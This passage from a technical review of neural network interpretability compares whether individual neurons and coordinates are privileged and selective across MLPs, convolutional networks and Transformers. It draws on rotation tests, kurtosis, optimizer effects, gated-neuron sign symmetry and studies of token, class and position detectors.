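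The two studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations and judged by eye whether they had something in common. A random direction can easily pass this test, because the images furthest along any one direction tend to have similar activation vectors, and a trained network gives similar vectors to similar images. Several of their digit examples, for both neurons and random directions, consist almost entirely of 2s, and any row of 2s has some stroke in common. They also didn't count how often neurons and random directions were interpretable, so they could have missed even a large difference. They acknowledge that the top images don't explain how a layer responds to other images.

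If the ten images that most strongly activate a direction all show dogs, but it responds only slightly less strongly to many unrelated things, it would look meaningful by Szegedy and colleagues' method. It would fail Network Dissection, which includes those weaker responses. The 80 percent drop in unique detectors after rotation could partly reflect many rotated directions detecting the same few concepts, so it doesn't mean that 80 percent of random directions are meaningless. The figure also comes from one layer of one network. It is still better evidence than the top images, because it comes from applying the same numerical test to the neurons and the rotated directions.

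Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's output, which later layers can undo. Brown and colleagues instead rotated the preactivations, so the nonlinearity acted along different axes. In a small convolutional network that was 92 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, they rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not make up for the rotations. The error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, and it rose more for later layers.

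For convolutional networks, there is evidence that the neuron axes matter both for the computation and for what people can interpret in it. The evidence for Transformer MLP blocks is less direct. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, meaning that a similarly small number of either can account for a model's behaviour. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. They did not compare neurons with random rotations of the same layer, but a rotation would normally spread the effect of 100 neurons over the whole layer. The theory covers standalone MLPs, since they are stacks of exactly the layers that Yamins and Nayebi analyze, but nobody seems to have repeated the AlexNet test on one.

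### Special coordinates in the residual stream

Attention heads and MLP blocks read from the residual stream through some weight matrices and write to it through others. Rotating the stream and adjusting these matrices to match doesn't change the function the model computes, as in the network without a nonlinearity, so the stream's coordinates should be arbitrary. The main exception is layer normalization, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each one its own multiplier. The argument doesn't apply to older convolutional networks with residual connections, such as ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows each addition.

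Researchers had noticed that in large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates went above 6 or below −6 somewhere in the test text.

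To avoid depending on an arbitrary cut-off, they computed the kurtosis of each token's vector:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\mu$ is their mean. If features point in random directions, the coordinates follow a normal distribution and $\kappa$ is about 3. If instead 1,279 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution and the remaining one is 20, $\kappa$ is about 74. A random rotation would spread the 20 over all the coordinates, changing each by around 0.6, and bring $\kappa$ back to about 3. Likewise, the trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

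Layer normalization was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails in the activations. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a form of RMS normalization that has a single multiplier for the whole vector, but the tails stayed as heavy or became heavier. Another possible cause was rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. If the model relied on its axes for precision, rotating them should raise the loss. The team rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted its matrices to match, and the loss barely changed from 3.02.

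They then trained two models with fixed rotations built in. In the first, every layer read from the stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates, where the layers do their computation. In the second, every read and write had its own random rotation, so no two layers shared coordinates, and the inputs to the layers had only slight tails. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one. A Transformer can therefore work without special coordinates, which become pronounced only when many layers share the same axes.

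### The role of the optimizer

After ruling out other causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the optimizer that most Transformers use in some form. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 1), stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights along (3, 1), while Adam moves them along (1, 1). If the coordinates were rotated so that the same gradient lay along one axis, Adam would follow it exactly. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's.

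In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared optimizers by training GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They tested Adam, SGD and RMSProp, which scales steps as Adam does but doesn't average the gradients themselves. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. Softmax turns attention scores into weights, and most of the models used a modified version that allows the weights to sum to less than one.

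| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMS, single multiplier | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMS, single multiplier | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | RMS, single multiplier | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | RMS, single multiplier | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMS, single multiplier | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
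| OrthoAdam | RMS, one multiplier per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Layer normalization | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | RMS, single multiplier | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The model trained by SGD without momentum predicts text much worse than the others, so its low kurtosis could be a sign of incomplete training. But SGD with momentum gave a better perplexity than Adam, and its kurtosis was only 5, though it needed eight times as many training steps. OrthoAdam is the cleanest comparison because it differs from Adam only in the axes it uses. It reached nearly the same perplexity in the same number of steps, with a kurtosis of 3.0.

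The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause. Even with OrthoAdam, the heavy tails come back with layer normalization, with a separate multiplier for each coordinate, or with the ordinary softmax. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues, who showed only that the tails can arise without layer normalization. The softmax effect is mostly confined to the first token. In a longer run with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, the kurtosis was 446 at that token and 20 at the others.

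### Whether these coordinates carry information

High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are unusual, but not that they represent anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the very large ones are by-products of the optimizer, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input.

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, compared a layer's coordinates with fMRI recordings from one person who had looked at photographs. They first predicted the brain responses from all the coordinates by regression, then kept only the coordinates with the largest coefficients and fitted the regression again. If a few coordinates are specialized in the same way as the brain responses, the prediction should remain good. They repeated this after a random rotation of the activations, and also with principal components, the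 directions in which the activations vary most. A regression on all the coordinates predicts equally well in each case, so any difference after the selection shows how concentrated the information is in a few coordinates.

In some vision Transformers, the model's own coordinates did as well as the principal components and clearly better than random rotations, although no nonlinearity acts on the outputs of these layers. Other models showed little specialization. Specialization depended on training even when the architecture was the same. Vision Transformers trained to match images to captions, or trained on images without labels, had more specialized coordinates than those trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One participant and a handful of models are too few to determine which aspect of the training matters.

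In language models the effect is consistent but small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied 12 models, including three that are not Transformers. They used one set of sentences to match each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on different sentences. They repeated this after rotating the coordinates at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own coordinates and 0.25 with rotated ones, and it was higher with the models' own coordinates in all 12 pairs of models. The models' own coordinates also matched brain responses, grammatical correctness and ratings of how pleasant a word is better than rotated ones did.

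A rotation optimized to match other models and linguistic features did far better than the models' own coordinates, which is why the paper calls those coordinates "partially canonical". The paper contrasts this with work by Khosla and colleagues on convolutional networks, where the existing axes come much closer to the best possible ones.

Most of the effect comes from training. In Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training, the advantage over random rotations averaged 0.003 at the start, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. A few MLP block neurons may contribute most of a residual coordinate's input, so that the coordinate takes on their tuning. Adam could encourage this by scaling the update of each output weight separately, but nobody has tested this.

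Early layers may also determine which coordinates later layers use. Brown and colleagues gave pairs of vision Transformers the same first blocks and trained the remaining layers from different starting weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to make the later layers match much better.

### Gated neurons have no fixed sign

The coordinate-wise multiplication in gated MLP blocks also gives them a privileged basis. But positive and negative activations are interchangeable in a way that they are not for ReLU. A gated neuron adds the following vector to the residual stream:

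$$\text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$$

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* points out that flipping the signs of both $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ leaves a neuron's contribution to the residual stream unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the gate's preactivation is 2 and the linear branch $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 3. Swish turns the 2 into 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If one of the output weights is 0.5, the neuron adds 2.64 to the corresponding coordinate of the stream. After the flip, the activation is −5.28 and the weight is −0.5, so the neuron still adds 2.64.

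The two versions behave identically, but a researcher who lists the texts with the highest activations would find French for one and something else for the other. Each neuron can flip independently, so a block with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ equivalent versions. A ReLU neuron has no such symmetry, because ReLU turns 3 into 3 but −3 into 0. The gate vector's sign is fixed for the same reason, because Swish turns 2 into 1.76 but −2 into −0.24.

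Comparisons with ReLU networks therefore have to ignore the sign of a gated neuron or examine both ends of its range. The matching method that De Varda and colleagues applied to the residual stream ignores the sign, because it pairs coordinates by the absolute value of their correlation. Another option is to choose a standard sign, for example by flipping neurons so that $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ point in roughly the same direction. But these two vectors are nearly perpendicular in many neurons, so a tiny difference in the weights would decide the sign.

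The relation between $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ doesn't have this problem, since both change sign together. *Understanding Gated Neurons* uses it to distinguish neurons that strengthen a direction they detect in the stream from neurons that weaken it. In all 12 models it covers, strengthening neurons are more common in the early and middle layers, and the later layers tend towards weakening neurons.

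The sign of a neuron's output still matters once the weights are fixed. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) altered the small negative outputs of Swish in selected neurons of a language model. Making these outputs positive harmed the model's predictions more than setting them to zero.

### Privileged axes without a single meaning

A privileged axis allows a neuron to have one clear meaning but doesn't guarantee it. Superposition can occur in a layer with ReLU, and the nonlinearity may even make it easier. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that overlapping features would interfere in a purely linear network, and that networks use nonlinearities to deal with this. A threshold that removes noise from one feature can also remove weak signals from other features that share the neuron.

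*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated images that strongly activate particular neurons in the fully connected layers at the end of image classifiers. The images for one neuron repeatedly showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the search started, while those for other neurons showed a single recognizable thing, such as an arch or a quail-like bird. Both types of neuron occur in the same kind of layer, so the architecture can't explain the difference.

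Even when the data have a simple structure that individual neurons could represent, training may not align the neurons with it. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) trained small ReLU encoders on artificial data generated from five known variables. The encoders preserved the information about these variables well, but their neurons sometimes aligned with the variables only slowly, and this depended a good deal on the starting weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the alignment faster and more reliable. How closely neurons match the variables can therefore depend on a training setting, even when the architecture stays the same.

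A polysemantic neuron can still be more informative than a random direction. De Varda and colleagues make this point about residual coordinates, which may respond to several features and still be more selective for one of them than a random mixture would be. Rotation tests measure that advantage, but they don't measure whether a neuron has only one meaning.

Looking for better directions doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a direction's effect can depend on how strongly it is active. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU($s$ − 1), where $s$ is the strength of a feature. The neuron outputs 0 when $s$ is 0.5 and 1 when $s$ is 2. Making the feature stronger can therefore change which neurons respond, as well as how much they respond.

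## Selective neurons found in each architecture

Researchers have found selective neurons in all three architectures. What these neurons respond to depends on the type of network, the training task, the depth of the layer and how strict the test is.

### Digit and clothing neurons in MLPs

An MLP that classifies handwritten digits has one output per digit, and its hidden layers might also contain a neuron for each digit. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, looked for such neurons in 78 MLPs with one or four hidden layers. Each MLP was trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), Fashion (equally small images of ten kinds of clothing) or Iris (four measurements each for 150 flowers of three species). Martin scored every neuron on the inputs that its network classified correctly.

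| | Iris | MNIST | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4,194 | 3,529 | 1,824 |
| Average class selectivity index | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Average informedness | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Neurons with precision above 0.75 | 97% | 40% | 32% |
| Neurons that separate one class completely | 2,800 | 6 | 6 |

A neuron separates a class completely if every member of the class activates it more strongly than any input outside the class. To measure precision, Martin examined the n inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, where n is the number of members in the class. This is much stricter than examining the top 60.

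Neurons in the MNIST networks are more selective than those in the Iris networks by the class selectivity index, but much less selective by the other measures. One MNIST neuron scored 1.0 on the index because it responded only to images of the digit 1, but less than 0.01 on informedness because it responded to so few images. Iris is also an easy case, because it has only three classes and one species has much smaller petals than the other two. An MLP can therefore contain many neurons that separate a class or almost none, depending on the data.

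Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, studied the conditions under which selective neurons appear. They generated their own data to control its structure. Each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros. Each of the ten classes had its own block of 50 positions, which were all ones in members of that class, and the other 450 positions were random. The networks had one hidden layer, usually with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. All the networks learned the task perfectly, and usually 0 to 10 percent of their hidden neurons separated one class from the rest.

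A neuron could do this by adding up the 50 positions in one class's block. If a third of the random positions are ones, the sum is 50 for members of that class and about 17 for everything else. Gale and colleagues then switched some of the ones in the block to zeros at random. They found fewer separating neurons as they switched more ones, and none at 40 percent. At that level, a member of the class has only about 30 ones in its block. With 500 inputs, chance variation is enough to make the two groups overlap, so even a neuron that counted the right positions could no longer separate them.

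The number of separating neurons was also higher when each class had fewer examples, and it peaked in networks with about 1,000 hidden neurons. Martin later confirmed that structure in the data matters, finding that selectivity rose as the link between inputs and classes became less arbitrary and more systematic.

Most classifiers have one output neuron per class. Gale and colleagues used a different output code in their main experiments because they thought one output per class might encourage single-class neurons in the hidden layer. When they tried it, such neurons became very rare. They concluded that these neurons are unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier. This agrees with their later study of AlexNet, which found no completely separating neurons in the last three hidden layers, and with the six neurons in Martin's MNIST networks. But the Iris networks also had one output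 per class, and two thirds of their neurons separated a species. In Martin's networks with four hidden layers, average informedness was lowest in the first layer, at 0.64, and highest in the last, at 0.74. An easy task may therefore outweigh the effect of the output code.

Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, increased the number of separating neurons mainly at rates higher than people normally use. The average number was 18 without dropout, 16 at a rate of 20 percent, 21 at 50 percent, 35 at 70 percent and 74 at 90 percent. Gale and colleagues suggest that single-class neurons protect a network against dropout. If information about a class is spread over the whole layer, a dropout rate of 20 percent always removes some of it. A single neuron for the class stays on 80 percent of the time, and with two copies the network loses both only 4 percent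 of the time.

The activation function seems to matter less. In Martin's networks with one hidden layer, the average class selectivity index was 0.91 with ReLU neurons and 0.64 with sigmoid neurons. However, of the networks that learned their task, 12 of the 19 with ReLU and 12 of the 32 with sigmoid were trained on Iris, so much of this gap could come from the data. On the generated data, where both had the same task, the ReLU networks had only a few more separating neurons.

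### Convolutional networks become more class-selective with depth

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, examined VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each neuron they took the 100 images that activate it most strongly and counted the classes among them. Their index is

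$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $M$ the number of classes. It is 1 if all the images belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different one.

They report no class selectivity in the shallow layers, but they also mention a second-layer neuron for digital clocks, so "hardly any" would be more accurate. In the third layer, about 5 percent of neurons were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half scored above 0.6, and for 20 percent of neurons, the 100 images came from fewer than 20 classes.

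A score of 0.6 means that the 100 images come from about 40 classes. A random set of 100 ImageNet photographs would come from about 95 classes, so the neuron is far more selective than chance, but it is also far from responding to only one class. The score also depends on how fine-grained the labels are. ImageNet treats more than a hundred dog breeds as separate classes, so a neuron that responds perfectly to dogs could still score badly. Because the index uses only the images that activate the neuron most strongly, it has the same weakness as precision.

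Part of the increase with depth follows from the architecture. A neuron in VGG-M's first layer receives a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, which can contain an edge or a colour but is usually too small for a ladybird. By the fifth layer, the patch is 139 × 139 pixels. In a standalone MLP, every neuron in the first layer receives the whole input. This could explain why informedness rose only from 0.64 to 0.74 across the layers of Martin's MLPs, though those figures combine results from three data sets.

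Colour selectivity, by contrast, is less common in deeper layers. Rafegas and colleagues found that about 40 percent of neurons in the first layer and 30 percent in the second were selective for a colour, compared with about 20 percent in deeper layers. VGG-M relies on colour, since its error rate rose from 27.5 to 51.1 percent when they removed colour from the photographs.

Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in AlexNet using Network Dissection. The first two layers contained mostly colour and texture detectors, while more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. The two methods use different labels and definitions of selectivity, so their agreement about how selectivity changes with depth is more convincing than either result alone.

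### Which convolutional networks have the most detectors

Bau and colleagues also compared four convolutional architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152, a very deep residual network, had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that deeper networks may allow more interpretable neurons. But GoogLeNet has more layers than VGG-16 and had fewer detectors, so depth alone can't explain the ranking.

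Width is another possible cause, since a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and widening its fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels. The wider layer had many more unique detectors, though the network's classification accuracy was slightly lower. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels made no significant difference. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so some of its advantage over AlexNet may be due to width.

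The training task also has a large effect. All four architectures were tested with object and scene data, and networks trained to recognize scenes had more unique detectors than those trained to recognize objects. An earlier study by Zhou and others had found object detectors in scene networks, including a neuron for table lamps. The training data had no lamp labels, but a lamp is evidence that a photograph shows a bedroom or living room. Broden, the data set that supplies the concepts, also draws heavily on a collection of labelled scenes, which may favour networks trained on scenes.

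Bau and colleagues then kept AlexNet's architecture nearly the same and trained it on many tasks. Scene recognition produced the largest number of unique detectors. Networks that learned from unlabelled data, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or putting video frames in order, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to match pictures with sounds had some detectors for objects that make sounds, such as people and cars. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its inputs had no colour.

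Without dropout, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. This resembles the MLP result, in which high dropout rates led to more neurons selective for a single class. However, Gale and colleagues applied dropout to the layer in which they counted neurons, while Bau and colleagues counted detectors in a convolutional layer of AlexNet, which uses dropout only in its later, fully connected layers.

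A detector in this sense can still respond to more than one thing. In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), Bau and colleagues found one channel that marks both horses and dogs, and another that marks both white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. They describe these as generalizations. The first channel may respond to something that four-legged animals have in common, and the second to a smooth, pale, elongated shape. Whether such channels are polysemantic therefore depends on whether one can find a description that covers all their images.

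### Words and positions in language models

In language models, researchers have looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens, positions or kinds of text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so it is always clear whether a neuron is active. They call a neuron a token detector if it meets two conditions:

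1. A group of at most five tokens accounts for at least 95 percent of the neuron's activations.
2. The neuron is active at least 95 percent of the time when one of these tokens occurs.

This test includes weak activations as well as strong ones, so it is much stricter than looking only at the top examples. In the largest model, 5,351 of the roughly 2.4 million neurons (about 0.2 percent) are token detectors. One responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space, and another responds to "he", "him" and "himself".

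Token detectors are more precise than the object detectors in convolutional networks, but detecting a token is also an easier task. The model receives "weather" as a single token with its own vector, while an image classifier must recognize a bus from thousands of pixels that change with angle and light.

Each layer of the largest model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly detect different tokens and together cover more than 10,000. For more than 80 percent of token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that activate the neuron. For example, the "weather" neuron makes the model less likely to predict "weather" and more likely to predict words such as "patterns" and "conditions". Voita and colleagues interpret this as the neurons removing information about the current token, which the model needs less as it moves towards predicting the next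 one.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found much less specialized neurons in the early layers of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It tested for 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons could distinguish a term almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. On a much larger sample of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated one of these neurons most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher could easily conclude that the neuron responds only to those words.

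Several such neurons can still identify a term together. For example, three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond to different phrases. The sum of their activations is high for "social security" and lower for nearly everything else. Two-token phrases are well suited to superposition because only one can end at any position, so the neurons never need to represent two at once.

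The results for OPT and Pythia are compatible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token combinations, so a model can have dedicated neurons for some common words but not for every phrase. Model size also matters, because larger OPT models had more neurons for particular tokens and phrases, and the largest were far larger than any Pythia model. Token detectors are a small share of all neurons, so most early neurons in OPT could still be polysemantic.

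Other neurons respond to a token's position. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active, which is high if knowing the position makes the activation much easier to predict. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons each switch on and off over regular ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole text. The larger models have only less exact position neurons, such as ones that are active only near the beginning.

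### Topics in the middle layers, predictions at the end

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found apparently monosemantic neurons mostly in the middle layers of Pythia. They respond to the kind of text, such as French, patent documents or code in a particular programming language. One neuron responds to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. A feature for the kind of text may have its own neuron because it helps predict almost every token in the text and can occur together with many other features, which would cause interference in superposition.

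These labels are easy to get slightly wrong. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were section headings. The score was high anyway because the text without titles was chosen at random and contained few headings. Neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in a particular sport turned out to respond to words about that sport in general, and one supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada instead.

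Gurnee and colleagues give the most systematic catalogue of neurons in GPT-2, but it covers only the small minority that had a close counterpart in separately trained models. They tested each neuron against several hundred labels, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun", and computed how much a label reduces the variance of its activation $v$:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

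Here $y$ is 1 for tokens with the label and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label. The score equals the square of the correlation between the label and the activation. For example, if a neuron averages 3 on the 1 percent of tokens with a label and 0 on the others, with a variance of 0.01 in each group, its score is about 0.90.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, neurons for single words were most common in the first two layers, and neurons for positions in the first three. Neurons that responded to the previous token were most common slightly later. Neurons for grammatical features, such as plurals or negation, appeared throughout the network. The model also had neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, which responded most strongly to the letter alone and less strongly to words that begin with it.

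In the second half of the network, many neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the next token. The skew, a measure of asymmetry, shows whether a neuron makes its tokens more or less likely, which vocabulary kurtosis can't. Gurnee and colleagues call the two types prediction neurons and suppression neurons. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network until near the end, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. The pattern was the same in five GPT-2 models with different starting weights and much the same in five larger Pythia models.

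Surprisingly, a suppression neuron for year tokens is more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that combining several prediction and suppression neurons, whose errors are partly independent, gives a better estimate than one neuron could.

Most neurons in language models don't fit any of these categories neatly. In 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons, and the descriptions generally predicted the neurons' activations poorly. They also found that larger models have fewer neurons with good descriptions. Larger OPT models do have more token detectors, but these make up too small a share of the neurons to affect the average quality of the descriptions much.

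### What gated models change

Nearly all of these findings come from ReLU or GELU models, and gated neurons require different tests. The token detector test relies on exact zeros, which Swish almost never produces, so researchers would have to choose a cut-off and treat positive and negative activations separately. For example, a neuron's gate might open for any day of the week, while its linear branch is positive for "Monday" and negative for "Friday". Both tokens activate the neuron, but they push the residual stream in opposite directions. A test that only checks whether the neuron is active would not distinguish these two effects.

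The early layers may also work differently. In GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that fire very often have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. These neurons weaken the direction they detect, and most are in the first quarter of the network. In the models covered by *Understanding Gated Neurons*, the later layers tend towards weakening neurons instead. Part of the difference could come from what each study counted, since neurons that fire very often may be a small and unusual group. Still, the claim that early neurons mainly remove information needs a new test before it is extended to gated models. The late suppression neurons in GPT-2 fit the gated pattern better.

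Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons can describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features weakens an earlier argument against studying neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the scarcity of matching neurons across GPT-2 models as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. Both results can be right, because a neuron can help explain one model without recurring in others. It doesn't need a single meaning either, so *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* describes several components of a neuron's weights separately instead of looking for one label for the whole neuron.

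### How selectivity changes during training

A neuron's selectivity in a trained network may be left over from earlier in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, computed the class selectivity index throughout the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data in all four of the network's main groups of layers, which they number 4 to 7. It then fell over the next three to five passes and levelled off in groups 4 to 6, but stayed high in group 7, the last before the output.

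The proposed explanation is that the network is almost linear at the start of training, so early and late layers compute similar things. The early layers can then learn a crude form of the classification, which the residual connections pass on to the later layers. Consistent with this, the activations of early and late layers were very similar at first and became much less so as selectivity fell. Preventing the early rise in selectivity made the trained network less accurate, so the rise seems to have some use.

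Bau and colleagues found a similar starting point in AlexNet. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million scene photographs used for training. The channels did not become texture detectors first and object detectors later. These channels were in the last convolutional layer, but selectivity in ResNet-50 fell only in the earlier layers, so the AlexNet result can't confirm or rule out the same fall.

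There is no sign of such a fall in selectivity in GPT-2, although the evidence is about whether neurons match across models, not how selective they are. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons with closely matching activations in five separately trained models. These neurons appeared early in training and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 percent of them still had counterparts at later stages. They usually have a clear interpretation, but these figures would not capture a temporary rise in selectivity among other neurons.

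### Separating the architecture from the task

| Part of the network | Convolutional image classifiers | Language Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | Colours, edges and textures | Single words, phrases and positions |
| Middle layers | Textures and parts, some classes | Languages and other kinds of text |
| Last layers | Objects and classes | Sets of possible next tokens |

In both architectures, neurons near the input respond to features close to the form of the input, and neurons near the output relate closely to what the network has to produce. The difference in the first row comes mainly from the inputs. A pixel carries almost no information about what is in a photograph, so the first layers of an image classifier can't be very selective for objects. A token is often a whole word, so even the first layer of a language model can have a neuron that responds to only one word.

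A convolutional network trained on text should then also have neurons for words and phrases. Jacovi and others found such neurons in small convolutional text classifiers in 2018. Voita and colleagues, who cite this result, consider it almost trivial in such a small network, which is fair, since a filter that covers three tokens is by design a template for three-token phrases. The result still shows that phrase detectors don't require a Transformer.

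The last row reflects the training task. The image classifiers in these studies have at most 1,000 classes, which their last layers have to separate. A language model has to give a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, and many continuations are often plausible, so a neuron that rules out a group of tokens can be as useful as one that promotes a group. Training AlexNet on different tasks changed its detectors while the architecture stayed nearly the same, which supports this explanation. There is no equally direct comparison for language models here, because OPT, GPT-2 and Pythia all learned to predict the next token.

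Some types of neuron depend on the architecture. A convolutional filter applies the same weights across the whole image, so apart from effects at the edges, a channel can't respond to one fixed position. A Transformer's MLP block also applies the same weights to every token, but the token's vector can carry information about its position. OPT adds this information at the input. Voita and colleagues trained a version without this step and still found neurons that depend strongly on position, probably because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens near the start of a text have fewer tokens to attend to than later ones.

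Other neurons act on attention heads. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't give every token zero weight. Many heads instead give most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which adds very little to their output. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that a typical head takes from this marker is about 19 times smaller than the average vector from other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to switch heads off by increasing the heads' attention to the marker. When they removed one such neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head gave less attention to the marker and its output grew. Standalone MLPs and ordinary convolutional networks have no attention heads, so they can't contain such neurons.

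## Studies that apply one measure to several architectures

Most of the findings so far come from studies that used different measures, so an apparent difference between AlexNet and GPT-2 could be due to the measures. A few studies apply the same measure to several architectures, though their networks still differ in other ways, such as training data, task or size.

### How well people can predict a neuron's responses

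In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people can learn from examples what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images from the top of the unit's activation range and nine from the bottom. They then picked which of two new images, one from each end, activates the unit more, a task where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

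Seven of the nine models were convolutional networks: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, a widened ResNet-50 and three ordinary ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The other two were vision Transformers, one trained on ImageNet and one trained to match images to captions (CLIP). For each model, at least 63 people judged units from a random sample of 84, with 30 people seeing each unit.

When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for each of the nine models. ConvNeXt and the vision Transformers scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. The task was the same for every model and all the photographs came from ImageNet, but each unit had its own selection of photographs. The models also differed in size, training data and training method.

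The 80 percent accuracy applies only to the extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two of the ResNet-50s with new images from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and accuracy fell sharply. People may therefore recognize what activates a unit most strongly without understanding its other responses. Measuring precision only among the strongest inputs has the same weakness. The vision Transformers weren't given this harder test, so they could differ from convolutional networks on it.

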